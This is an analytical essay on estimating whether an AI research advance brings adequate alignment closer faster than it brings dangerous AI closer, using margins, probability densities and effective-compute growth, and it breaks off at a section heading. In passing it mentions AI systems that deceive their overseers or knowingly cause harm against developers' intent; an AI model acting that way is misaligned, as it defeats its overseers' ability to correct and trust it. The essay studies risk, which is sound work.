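# Estimating whether an AI advance brings alignment closer faster than it brings catastrophe closer

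## The claim that safety gains can pay for capability gains

Research that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems easier to control often makes them more powerful too. Researchers who worry that a future AI system could cause a catastrophe therefore have to ask whether their own work helps or hurts. Some argue that their work is good on net because it advances alignment (getting a system to act as its developers intend) more than it advances capabilities (roughly, what a system can do).

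Gains in alignment and gains in capabilities have no common unit, so one can't be subtracted from the other. For example, a method might cut a model's dishonest answers by a third and raise its score on a mathematics test by four points. One way around this is to measure both kinds of gain in time. AI that could cause a catastrophe may arrive at some date, and people may learn how to align it by some date. An advance can bring both dates closer, and we can at least ask by how many days it moves each one.

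### Capabilities, alignment and misalignment

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives examples of general capabilities, such as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its ability to make sequences of decisions, and its reasoning on typical problems. It divides safety research into four branches: alignment, which covers hazards in the model itself, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power; robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations); monitoring (noticing hazards); and systemic safety (reducing risks in the institutions around a system). Safety is therefore broader than alignment, though writers often use the two words interchangeably. For example, a filter that stops a criminal from using a chatbot makes people safer without making the chatbot more aligned.

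*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that matches the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper usefully defines a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It uses "knowingly" very broadly, so that even an instinctive bias from training counts. Misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm, is a separate category. Mistakes are another, as when an AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

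Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, which are distinct from misalignment, so capabilities research does improve safety somewhat. This doesn't mean it improves alignment, because a more capable system with the wrong goals is also better at pursuing them.

### Why one piece of work often advances both

Hendrycks and Mazeika give examples of capability work that helps safety and of safety work that raises capabilities. Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, raises accuracy and also helps with several robustness and monitoring goals. An agent with a better internal model of the world can do more and is also less likely to cause unwanted side effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and researchers often present it as a way to teach human values. Training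 on users' preferences over everyday tasks can also make a model smarter, because users prefer smarter models. Work on truthfulness can raise capabilities too, because truthfulness includes accuracy, which is a capability, as well as honesty and calibration (confidence that matches the chance of being right).

They call this side effect, in which safety work speeds up general capabilities, a capabilities externality. They picture a researcher who starts from one model and wants a better score on some safety metric. She can produce a model that improves only on that metric, or one that also improves on general capabilities. Both count as progress on the metric, but the second model's overall effect on safety is unclear.

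Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted anomaly detection, the ability to flag inputs unlike those in the training data, against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The two rose together in ordinary models, but some methods improved detection without much gain in accuracy, so at least one safety goal can be advanced without much gain in capability. The mathematician John von Neumann was more pessimistic about technology in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his 1955 prediction that any division into useful and harmful subjects "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade". The two positions are compatible, because a benchmark measures what a method does when it is published, whereas von Neumann had in mind what whole fields do with ideas over years. An alignment method that doesn't change accuracy in its first paper may still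 be used later in a commercial product, and the original measurement would miss that.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure their effect on both safety and capabilities and to improve the ratio between them. This is more disciplined than asserting a benefit without evidence, but it comes close to accepting that safety gains can offset capability gains, since a method that doubles a safety score and adds a little general capability would pass. Their stricter advice is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Some researchers say they need stronger models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems do not require such models, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway.

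### Why dates matter

A ratio of scores doesn't account for time. If dangerous AI arrives in ten years, an alignment method that takes twelve is of little use, however good it is. This concern shapes Shah and colleagues' whole approach. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can apply quickly to current training processes over those that could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

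*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when rival developers race, each level of capability lasts for a shorter period, so researchers have less time to study systems at that level before the next ones appear. This lowers the expected safety progress at every level, and therefore the total by the time developers reach any given level. Competition also pulls people and AI labour away from safety work, which reduces progress further.

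These arguments do not justify unlimited delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes risks that accumulate each year from risks that come with the arrival of a particular technology. It concludes that one more year before superintelligent AI arrives might reduce the total risk, because AI probably carries the largest risk of the second kind. A delay of centuries would probably be unwise, since people would then face other dangerous technologies without superintelligent AI's help.

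### From Bostrom's principle to Soares's objection

The idea that the order of inventions matters is much older than the current debate about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, governments probably cannot prevent its development, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the sequence. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons.

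The 2002 paper also contains a rough precursor of the claim. Bostrom wrote that developments which help offence and defence equally are neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them and gains an advantage. This reasoning extends easily to the view that a development which helps defence more than offence is a gain, and then to the view that one which helps alignment more than capabilities is also a gain. The paper doesn't support delaying AI, though. Bostrom placed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting early, because it could help people manage the other dangers. Tomasik takes the opposite side on AI in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, warning that fast progress could produce extremely powerful tools before society has worked out how to use them well.

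Bostrom returned to the principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), passages of which appear in *Differential technological development*, an introductory essay. He addressed the objection that restraint is futile because somebody will develop any feasible technology sooner or later. He replied that it still matters when a technology arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances. He also observed that scientists raise the futility objection when a government proposes to cut their funding and almost never when it proposes to increase it, although in either case other researchers would do the work that went unfunded. He first suggested that this double standard comes from a self-serving bias, but allowed that national self-interest might explain some of it. The same bias could distort researchers' estimates of the net effect of their own work.

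The essay also draws on Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has tried to quantify such questions. Christiano argued that speeding up all progress does little for the distant future, because material progress must eventually reach its limits and starting earlier only makes the same events happen sooner. In his view, changing the relative speed of different kinds of progress can do far more.

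Later work made the principle more precise. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues published a preprint on when it might be viable, hoping to extend the discussion beyond the limited community that had taken it up. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* defines the principle as using risk-reducing interactions between technologies "by affecting their relative timing". For example, he suggests that the New World might have escaped massive pandemics if people had discovered vaccines before long sea voyages began. He also reviews attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers, and finds that none was fully effective, so he gives more attention to speeding up protective technologies than to stopping dangerous ones.

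All of this concerns the order in which technologies arrive, but slower development can also change how much time passes before a deadline. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates these two effects. If people are already working to reduce a risk, or will start soon, a later deadline lets them finish more of that work even if the order stays the same. Vaccines and bioweapons are separate products, so different people can hurry or delay each one, but in AI the research that brings alignment closer may also shorten the time left to achieve it.

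Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, criticized this claim in a 2022 note. He granted, for the sake of argument, that a piece of research might advance alignment more than capabilities. He thought most such research still does more harm than good, because some alignment work takes many calendar years no matter how many people join in. Comparing the amount of progress on each side doesn't account for that time.

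Soares aimed this objection chiefly at people who do capabilities work in large laboratories and justify it by saying that they also help with alignment, or that alignment will be easier with a nearly dangerous system to study. He thought a good future largely depended on alignment research, and he made an exception for some theoretical work that might advance capabilities, partly because he expected it to contribute to the slow part of the problem. His objection therefore does not settle the question for every advance, but anyone who makes the claim has to show what kind of alignment work the advance speeds up, as well as how much.

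### Who needs the estimate

The question first arises when a researcher chooses a project. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a worksheet for answering it, and *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, shows what an honest answer can look like. The paper expresses the hope that better RLHF will help with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research, and so narrow the gap between those tasks and easier ones. It calls this outcome uncertain and acknowledges that the work might contribute to other capability gains, but it doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

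Funders have to judge such statements with less information than the researchers have, and they have good reason to be suspicious. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that researchers may describe their work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers even when the advances are mostly in capabilities. Funders also have to ask whether the project would have gone ahead without the grant.

The safety tests that a laboratory usually runs before releasing a model don't measure whether the release would bring alignment closer faster than it brings catastrophe closer. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the company checks whether a model could cause severe harm and adds safeguards if it could. A model can pass that check and still change how soon alignment or catastrophe arrives, for instance by spurring competitors or by giving outside alignment researchers something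 better to study.

By 2026, the two effects have become harder to separate because laboratories use AI systems for both capabilities research and alignment research, so a better research assistant may speed up both. Shah and colleagues anticipated that if automated research accelerates AI progress, people will have little calendar time to notice and fix problems, and AI may have to do more of the safety work itself. Meanwhile, some laboratories have paused training or held back releases. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes the view that developers should buy time for protective measures as quite widespread among the leading laboratories. It also sketches how a model could include this effort. In the sketch, a harmful technology may become safe as people work on it, but the change may be slower the larger the technology's scale. Waiting would then give people more time both to learn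 about the risks and to reduce them.

The value of extra time depends on what researchers do with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models several rules for pacing AI development, each of which uses up a year of a developer's lead if safety research is as productive as the paper's fitted value. At a quarter of that productivity, a rule that caps risk raised the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. When research is less productive, development has to slow down more, and a lower monthly risk over many more months can add up to a higher total risk. The exact figure deserves little weight because the comparison depends on a modelling convention, but the result is a good reason not to treat every extra year as equally useful.

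### The order of the task

An estimate starts with what would have happened without the advance. If another group would have published the same method eight months later, the paper can be credited or blamed for a head start of at most eight months, and some of that lead may disappear before dangerous AI arrives.

The next step is to estimate, against that background, how many days earlier dangerous AI arrives because of the advance (the catastrophe shift) and how many days earlier adequate alignment methods arrive (the alignment shift). These need separate estimates because a method can spread quickly through commercial products and slowly through alignment research, or the reverse.

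The estimate then needs to weigh time lost now against time gained later. A year gained later may be worth more than a year lost now, if many more people will be working on alignment by then with better systems to study. Soares's objection is a reason to value the earlier year more, because adding people later cannot speed up work that has to be done in sequence.

It makes sense to combine the figures only after that, to see whether the advance brings alignment closer by more days than it brings catastrophe closer. The last step is to check how wrong the inputs could be before the sign of the net effect changes. A single paper's net effect may be a few days or less, so a modest error in any one input can turn an apparent gain into a loss.

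## Defining the two dates and the margin between them

Time to alignment is the calendar time until alignment methods are good enough for the first AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Time to catastrophe, or "time to doom", is the calendar time until somebody deploys an AI system that could cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned. The margin is the gap between the two:

margin = time to catastrophe − time to alignment

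A margin of plus two years means that people learn how to align dangerous AI two years before they deploy it. The margin is negative if they deploy it first.

The differential is the change that an advance makes to the margin. It depends on how many days closer the advance brings each date:

differential = alignment shift − catastrophe shift

For example, suppose dangerous AI would arrive in 3,000 days and adequate alignment in 3,100, a margin of minus 100 days. An advance brings alignment 30 days closer and dangerous AI 10 days closer. Alignment is then 3,070 days away and dangerous AI 2,990, so the margin is minus 80 days. The advance has improved the margin by 20 days, but alignment still comes too late.

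Either shift can be negative. A misleading result that causes alignment researchers to waste a month has a negative alignment shift, and a discovery that persuades developers to hold back a system has a negative catastrophe shift.

*Safety regulators*, an essay on how one technology can limit the harm from another, notes that discussions of differential technological development have often emphasized ratios of progress rates or of remaining work. A difference in days is more useful here because what matters is which date comes first, and the sign of the difference shows that. It also fits Sandberg's emphasis on relative timing.

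### What to fix before estimating anything

People can reach very different margins from the same evidence if they have different AI systems in mind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first is an AI that fully automates software engineering, and the last is one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group estimates that getting from the first to the last would take 18 months at full speed. Choosing the later system therefore adds 18 months to the time to catastrophe, far more than most single advances could. The later system is also harder to align, so the estimator has to use the same system for both dates.

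The definition refers to deployment because developers can build a system and then wait. In a working paper on when to develop superintelligence, Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Such a pause would add to the margin if researchers used it well. Deployment should include use inside the company that built the system, since a misaligned system can do damage there too.

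The estimator also has to say how good alignment must be to count as solved. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests calling the problem solved when the risk from the arrival of superintelligent AI falls to a level such as 1 in 1,000. As a guess, it puts the risk at 50% in 2022 and the reduction from each year of research at about one percentage point, so a solution would take about 50 years. Accepting a 10% risk instead would move the date ten years earlier.

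The standard affects the date differently if research removes a fixed proportion of the danger instead of a fixed number of points. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the proposed limit if nobody did any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, so reaching the limit takes at least 17.2 months. A limit twice as strict would add only 2.9 months. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show that the date depends on both the standard and how progress accumulates.

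The last thing to specify is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the advance. Cotton-Barratt stresses this for problems of unknown difficulty in a series of posts on choosing research priorities. Both shifts need the same counterfactual. A researcher might argue that the catastrophe shift is small because rivals would soon have found the capabilities part of her method, and that the alignment shift is large because nobody else would have applied the method to alignment. Both claims may be true, but she needs evidence for each. Otherwise she is using a different counterfactual for each shift and choosing the one that favors her work.

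### From days to the chance that alignment comes first

Nobody knows either date, and opinion on alignment has become more divided. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. People who agree with Garriga-Alonso would put the alignment date close to today, while others would put it decades away.

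It therefore makes sense to treat the margin as a probability distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that it follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of minus 3 years and a standard deviation of 6 years. Alignment comes first if the margin is above zero. Since zero is half a standard deviation above the mean, the chance that alignment comes first is about 31%.

An advance that adds one week to the margin changes the outcome only if alignment would otherwise have arrived less than a week too late. The probability of that is roughly the probability density of the margin at zero (the height of the curve there) multiplied by one week. Zero is half a standard deviation from the mean margin, where a standard normal curve has a height of 0.352. Dividing by the standard deviation of 6 years gives a density of about 0.059 per year. One week is 0.019 of a year, so the chance that alignment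 comes first rises by about 0.0011, or 0.11 percentage points.

Political scientists use the same reasoning to estimate the chance that one vote decides an election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be needed to win by the probability that the state's vote would be tied if so. They put the chance at about 1 in 60 million for an average American voter in 2008, and about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote was most likely to matter. Similarly, a week matters most when the two dates are likely to be close.

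The advance's effect is also uncertain, and it may differ between futures in which alignment turns out to be easy and futures in which it turns out to be hard. The general rule for small shifts is:

change in the chance that alignment comes first ≈ density of the margin at zero × expected differential when the margin is close to zero

This rule follows from a result in financial mathematics. *Conditional Expectation as Quantile Derivative* (Tasche, 2000) studies weighted sums of random quantities, such as a portfolio's return. As an investor increases the weight on one asset, the probability that the total falls below a given level decreases at a rate equal to the density of the total at that level multiplied by the asset's expected return when the total is exactly at that level. Here the existing margin takes the place of the portfolio, the differential takes the place of the asset, and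 the level is zero. The result requires the distribution to be smooth, as a normal curve is.

The condition "when the margin is close to zero" can reverse the verdict on an advance. Suppose that in half of all futures alignment is easy and arrives decades early, and the advance adds eight weeks to the margin. In the other half, which contains all the close races, it takes two weeks off the margin. The average differential is plus three weeks, yet the advance makes it less likely that alignment comes first. An estimator should ask what the advance would do in a close race, even if she thinks a close race is unlikely.

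The approximation works well for any shift that a single paper could plausibly cause. Under the illustrative curve, a gain of a whole year raises the chance by 6.1 percentage points, and the rule gives 5.9. The choice of curve matters much more:

| Mean margin (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Chance that alignment comes first | Value of one week (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 50% | 0.13 |
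| −3 | 6 | 31% | 0.11 |
| −3 | 3 | 16% | 0.15 |
| −3 | 12 | 40% | 0.06 |
| −10 | 6 | 5% | 0.03 |
| −10 | 3 | 0.04% | 0.001 |

Two people can disagree widely about the chance of success and still value a week similarly. Someone who gives alignment a 16% chance of coming first may value a week more than someone who gives it 50%. A week has little value only for people who are confident that the two dates are far apart, as in the last row.

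Even in that row, the answer depends heavily on how likely extreme outcomes are. In forecasting the 2016 US presidential election, pakremp estimated the chance of a tied state from the density at zero of a t distribution, which gives more weight to extreme outcomes than a normal curve. Replacing the normal curve here with the same kind of t distribution, while keeping the mean and standard deviation, makes a week about three times as valuable in the last row but only about 12% more valuable in the main example.

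*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) describes how the philosopher Toby Ord avoids choosing a particular curve. He assumes only that the distribution of vote shares has a single peak, and derives a minimum chance of casting the deciding vote from the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning. A similar argument works for the margin. Suppose its distribution has a single peak below zero, alignment has a 31% chance of coming first, and it can't come first by more than 20 years. The density then falls from zero to plus 20 years, so its height at zero must be at least the average over that range, which is 31% divided by 20 years. One week is therefore worth at least 0.03 percentage points. This is about a quarter of the value under the normal curve, but it rests on fewer assumptions.

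### Two units of alignment for one of capabilities

People who defend research that advances both alignment and capabilities sometimes say that it produces two units of progress on alignment for each unit on capabilities, but whether that ratio helps depends on what a unit measures.

If an estimator measures work in person-years, they must divide by the amount of work the field does each year to get calendar time. Imagine an advance that does 20 person-years of alignment work and 10 person-years of capabilities work. If alignment researchers produce 1,000 useful person-years annually, the advance saves them about seven days. If capabilities researchers produce 20,000, it saves them about four hours. With these invented figures, an advance that did 10 person-years of alignment work and 20 of capabilities work would still add to the margin, because it would save alignment researchers nearly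 four days and capabilities researchers less than nine hours.

If a field is growing, the estimator should divide by its expected output around the finish date, not its output today, because the saving appears at the end of the job. If alignment researchers will produce 2,000 person-years a year by then, the 20 person-years save less than four days. Headcount is also a poor measure of output when progress depends on computers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the speed of capabilities research grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, and also with the ability of the AI models that help.

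A better unit is a share of the remaining work. Suppose the remaining alignment work and the remaining capabilities work would each take 10 years at a steady rate, and an advance completes 2% of the alignment work and 1% of the capabilities work. The advance brings alignment 0.2 years closer and dangerous AI 0.1 years closer. The differential is 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

The two jobs need not take equally long. If the remaining alignment work takes *A* years and the remaining capabilities work takes *C* years, the same advance changes the margin by 0.02*A* − 0.01*C* years, which equals 0.01 × (2*A* − *C*). This is negative only if *C* is more than twice *A*. In that case alignment would have come first anyway:

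| Alignment work left (*A*) | Capabilities work left (*C*) | Margin before the advance | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10 years | −10 years | +110 days |
| 10 years | 10 years | 0 | +37 days |
| 10 years | 20 years | +10 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 30 years | +20 years | −37 days |

In the last row, the advance shortens alignment's 20-year lead by 37 days, but alignment still comes first. A 1:1 ratio would also preserve the order of the two dates, because doing 1% of each job shrinks the margin by 1% without changing its sign. So if work proceeds at steady rates and the 2:1 ratio describes shares of the remaining work, the advance cannot make catastrophe come first if alignment would have come first without it.

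This strong result depends on equally strong assumptions. A critic can dispute the ratio, since doubling a safety score does not necessarily complete any particular share of the remaining alignment work. A critic who accepts the ratio has to argue either that the work is uneven, as Soares does, or that a year lost now is worth more than a year gained later.

Comparing speeds can also mislead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a case where important capability changes are deployed faster than people can assess and respond to them. It points out that the gap between capability and control may still not be widening, because existing safeguards may already cover the new behaviour and each improvement in control may be large. The gap does widen if capability grows faster than control on a common scale. Even then, alignment may come first if it has less far to go.

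### Alignment that comes in degrees

The definition gives alignment a single completion date, but methods improve gradually, and a somewhat misaligned system may or may not cause a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two countries racing to build AGI. The probability that the AGI is aligned rises toward certainty with research time, but each extra year adds less than the one before.

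The differential still works in this case. Suppose an advance moves the whole schedule of alignment progress 30 days earlier and the deployment of dangerous AI 10 days earlier. At deployment, alignment research will have reached the stage it would otherwise have reached 20 days after the original deployment date. To value the advance, an estimator only needs to know how much the risk falls over those 20 days.

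*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that the risk falls by one percentage point a year. At that rate, a gain of one week lowers the risk by about 0.02 points, about a sixth of the value in the normal-curve example. If returns diminish, the value of a week depends on how far away dangerous AI is. For example, if the probability of success after *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), one more week is worth 0.12 points when dangerous AI is 5 years away and 0.03 points when it is 20 years away.

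The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the whole schedule moves. A technique that makes today's chatbots more honest brings forward the early stages of alignment, but it may do nothing for systems that can deceive their overseers. If so, its alignment shift counts as zero in the differential, even though the shift is large for weak systems, because the differential should include only the shift for dangerous ones.

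### Alignment that never arrives

Some people doubt that an alignment date exists. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes that position in its title. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes a more open view from the AI developer Anthropic, that building safe advanced AI could be anything from very easy to impossible.

If there is any chance that alignment is impossible, the average margin is minus infinity and useless as a summary. The chance that alignment comes first and the value of a week can still be calculated. For example, if alignment has a 20% probability of being impossible and the normal curve applies to the remaining 80%, the chance that alignment comes first falls from 31% to 25%, and the value of a week falls from 0.11 to 0.09 percentage points.

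However, the chance that alignment comes first doesn't account for the time lost if alignment is impossible. In that case, an advance that brings dangerous AI a month closer may deprive everyone of a month of ordinary life for no benefit. An estimator who takes impossibility seriously should add that loss separately.

Dangerous AI may never arrive either. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that a project keep measuring how hard alignment is, so that the project can halt before a catastrophe if it is not on track. If developers halted permanently, the time to catastrophe would be infinite, and the future would count as safe even without alignment.

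### Dates that move together

The two dates are likely to depend on some of the same things. A severe shortage of computer chips could delay both, and AI systems that do research could hasten both. Suppose the alignment date has a standard deviation of 4.8 years and the catastrophe date one of 3.6. If they are independent, the margin has a standard deviation of 6 years, as in the main example. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it drops to 4.3 years. With the mean still at minus 3, the chance that alignment comes first falls from 31% to 24%, while the value of a week rises from 0.11 to 0.14 percentage points. The chance falls because alignment comes first only if the margin is more than 3 years above its mean, which is less likely when the spread is narrower.

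Moving one date can also move the other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, suggests that alignment difficulties may slow capabilities, because developers can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research. An alignment advance might remove that obstacle. If it brings alignment 30 days closer and lets developers deploy dangerous AI 20 days sooner, the differential is 10 days. The 20 days count toward the catastrophe shift even though nobody meant to improve capabilities.

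In the extreme case, developers would refuse to deploy dangerous AI until they had aligned it. The margin would then never be negative, and every alignment advance might bring both dates forward equally, making the differential zero. The density rule would not apply, because the margin's probability would be concentrated at zero instead of spread smoothly around it. It would be more useful to ask how likely developers are to keep to their policy and whether they would know when alignment was good enough.

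### A catastrophe long after the first dangerous system

The definition counts alignment as late from the day dangerous AI is deployed. But that AI might operate for years before anything goes badly wrong, so late alignment could still prevent a disaster.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the distinction between one-off and accumulating risks to AI models. Step hazard is the one-off risk of moving to a stronger model, and state hazard is the risk that accumulates each month a model operates. If most of the danger comes from the step to the first dangerous system, alignment has to be ready by then, and the density rule is a good guide. If most of it is state hazard, the length of the delay matters. At a hazard of 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe before alignment arrives is 11% if alignment is one year late and 30% if it is three years late.

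With that 1% a month applied to the main example, alignment is still late with a probability of 69%, but the chance of catastrophe is only about 32%, because many late solutions arrive before any disaster. Gaining one week lowers that chance by about 0.09 percentage points, close to the earlier 0.11. The benefit now comes from every future in which alignment is late, since each has one week less of exposure, so an estimator has to consider the advance's effect in all of them, not only in close races.

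The hazard may also rise steeply after the first dangerous system appears. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, it climbs from about 0.5% a month to a rate of 1.20 a month, which would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month period. Dating the catastrophe from the first dangerous system would therefore set the deadline for alignment more than a year before most of the danger. It would be better to date it from the systems that carry most of the hazard and add the smaller risk from the earlier months separately.

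## Estimating how much sooner a research advance brings dangerous AI

An advance brings dangerous AI closer by roughly the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. If other researchers would have taken three weeks to get equally far, three weeks is a good first estimate of the catastrophe shift. This equal-progress method requires estimating the field's present speed, which people can at least try to measure, rather than a distant date.

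The first estimate is usually too high. An estimator has to correct for the possibility that somebody else might have found the same thing before dangerous AI arrives, and for the possibility that early progress may not make dangerous AI arrive sooner by the same amount.

### Turning a gain into days

Researchers often measure AI progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Anson Ho explains the idea in his Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, developers can do as much as if they had twice the compute.

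Suppose that effective compute is *C* today and grows exponentially at a rate *k*, and that dangerous AI arrives when it reaches some threshold *D*. Without the advance, that takes ln(*D*/*C*)/*k* years. An advance that raises effective compute by a proportion *e* changes the starting point to (1 + *e*)*C*, so the wait becomes ln(*D*/((1 + *e*)*C*))/*k* years. Subtracting one from the other gives:

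time saved = ln(1 + *e*)/*k*

The threshold has dropped out. The estimator doesn't need to know how capable a dangerous system is, or when it would otherwise arrive.

For example, suppose that each year training compute grows 5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so *k* is ln 15, or about 2.71. A method that raises effective compute by 20% saves (ln 1.2)/2.71 years, or about 25 days. A method that doubles it saves about three months.

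Few advances come with a measured gain in effective compute. An advance without one, such as a tool that helps researchers find bugs, may still save the field time, and the estimator can ask what share of a year's progress it contributes. Suppose the tool contributes a thousandth of a year's progress in capabilities research. If that research alone brought dangerous AI closer, the tool would make it arrive about nine hours sooner. In 2023 Christiano estimated that research accounts for less than 30% of total progress toward dangerous AI, with the rest coming from sources such as better computers, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people. By that estimate, the tool makes dangerous AI arrive less than three hours sooner.

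A research advance brings dangerous AI sooner only if it speeds up whoever will build that AI first. A 20% speedup at a company a year behind the leader doesn't change the date unless the leader learns of the advance or the company catches up.

### How fast effective compute grows

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect the main estimates of both trends. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although there is little public data on models trained since 2024. For algorithms, they cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. That figure covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate a slightly faster fall of 3.5-fold a year.

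*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates from other people, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. All three are roughly three- or fourfold a year.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the estimates are very uncertain. Ho now guesses that the growth rate is 10-fold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. He acknowledges a criticism that his earlier method might have overstated the rate by a factor of up to nine, because it assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. The error bars in the studies he reviews range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

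MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher central estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. That rate is the right one for estimating when a follower will catch up, but it probably overstates progress at the frontier, because followers can train on the outputs of stronger models and the leader can't.

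With training compute growing 5-fold a year, the estimates give these values for a 20% gain:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Days saved by a 20% gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 33 |
| Low end of Ho's range | 2-fold | 29 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 26 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 25 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 23 |
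| All stages, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 17 |
| High end of Ho's range | 50-fold | 12 |
| Catching up with existing models | 60-fold | 12 |

The estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 40, but the days saved differ by less than a factor of three, because the formula uses the logarithm of the growth rate. Even the extremes of 1.1-fold and 300-fold give 39 and 9 days. A given gain saves less time when the field is moving faster. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms improved 3-fold a year, the same 20% gain would save about 61 days.

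Benchmark scores provide a check that doesn't require separating compute from algorithms. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues find that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (2.718), so a 20% gain in effective compute adds about 1.2 points. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's version of the index, on which the company's models gained about 15.5 points a year until late 2025. At that rate, gaining 1.2 points takes 28 days, close to the 25 in the example.

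The more recent growth rate depends on where the analyst thinks the trend changed. If it changed with Opus 4.5, growth rose to 28.8 points a year, and the gain equals 15 days of progress. If it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose to 67.4 points a year, and the gain equals about 6 days. The 6-day estimate rests on only a few months of data, so 15 days is safer.

### How large the gain really is

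Misjudging the size of the gain can matter more than misjudging the field's speed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations, which they tested on small models, accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated that everything else in the literature added less than another 10-fold. Much of the remainder seems to come from innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of compute.

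The clearest case is the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, which modern language models use. Epoch AI reports that in the group's experiments the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 computing operations and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as many. At 15-fold growth a year, the first gain equals about eight months of progress and the second about fourteen. The estimator therefore needs the gain at the scale of the first dangerous systems, a scale nobody can test yet. The group's figures for the largest models are extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments.

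Many other improvements shrink or vanish at scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster, an average of 4.4% each. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each 1% of extra speed took roughly 16 hours of work, so an average improvement took about 70 hours. If such an improvement carried over to frontier models, one person could bring dangerous AI about six days closer with two weeks' work. That is hard to believe in a field with thousands of researchers. Most of these improvements are probably specific to the small model or already known to laboratories.

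### Whether early gains compound

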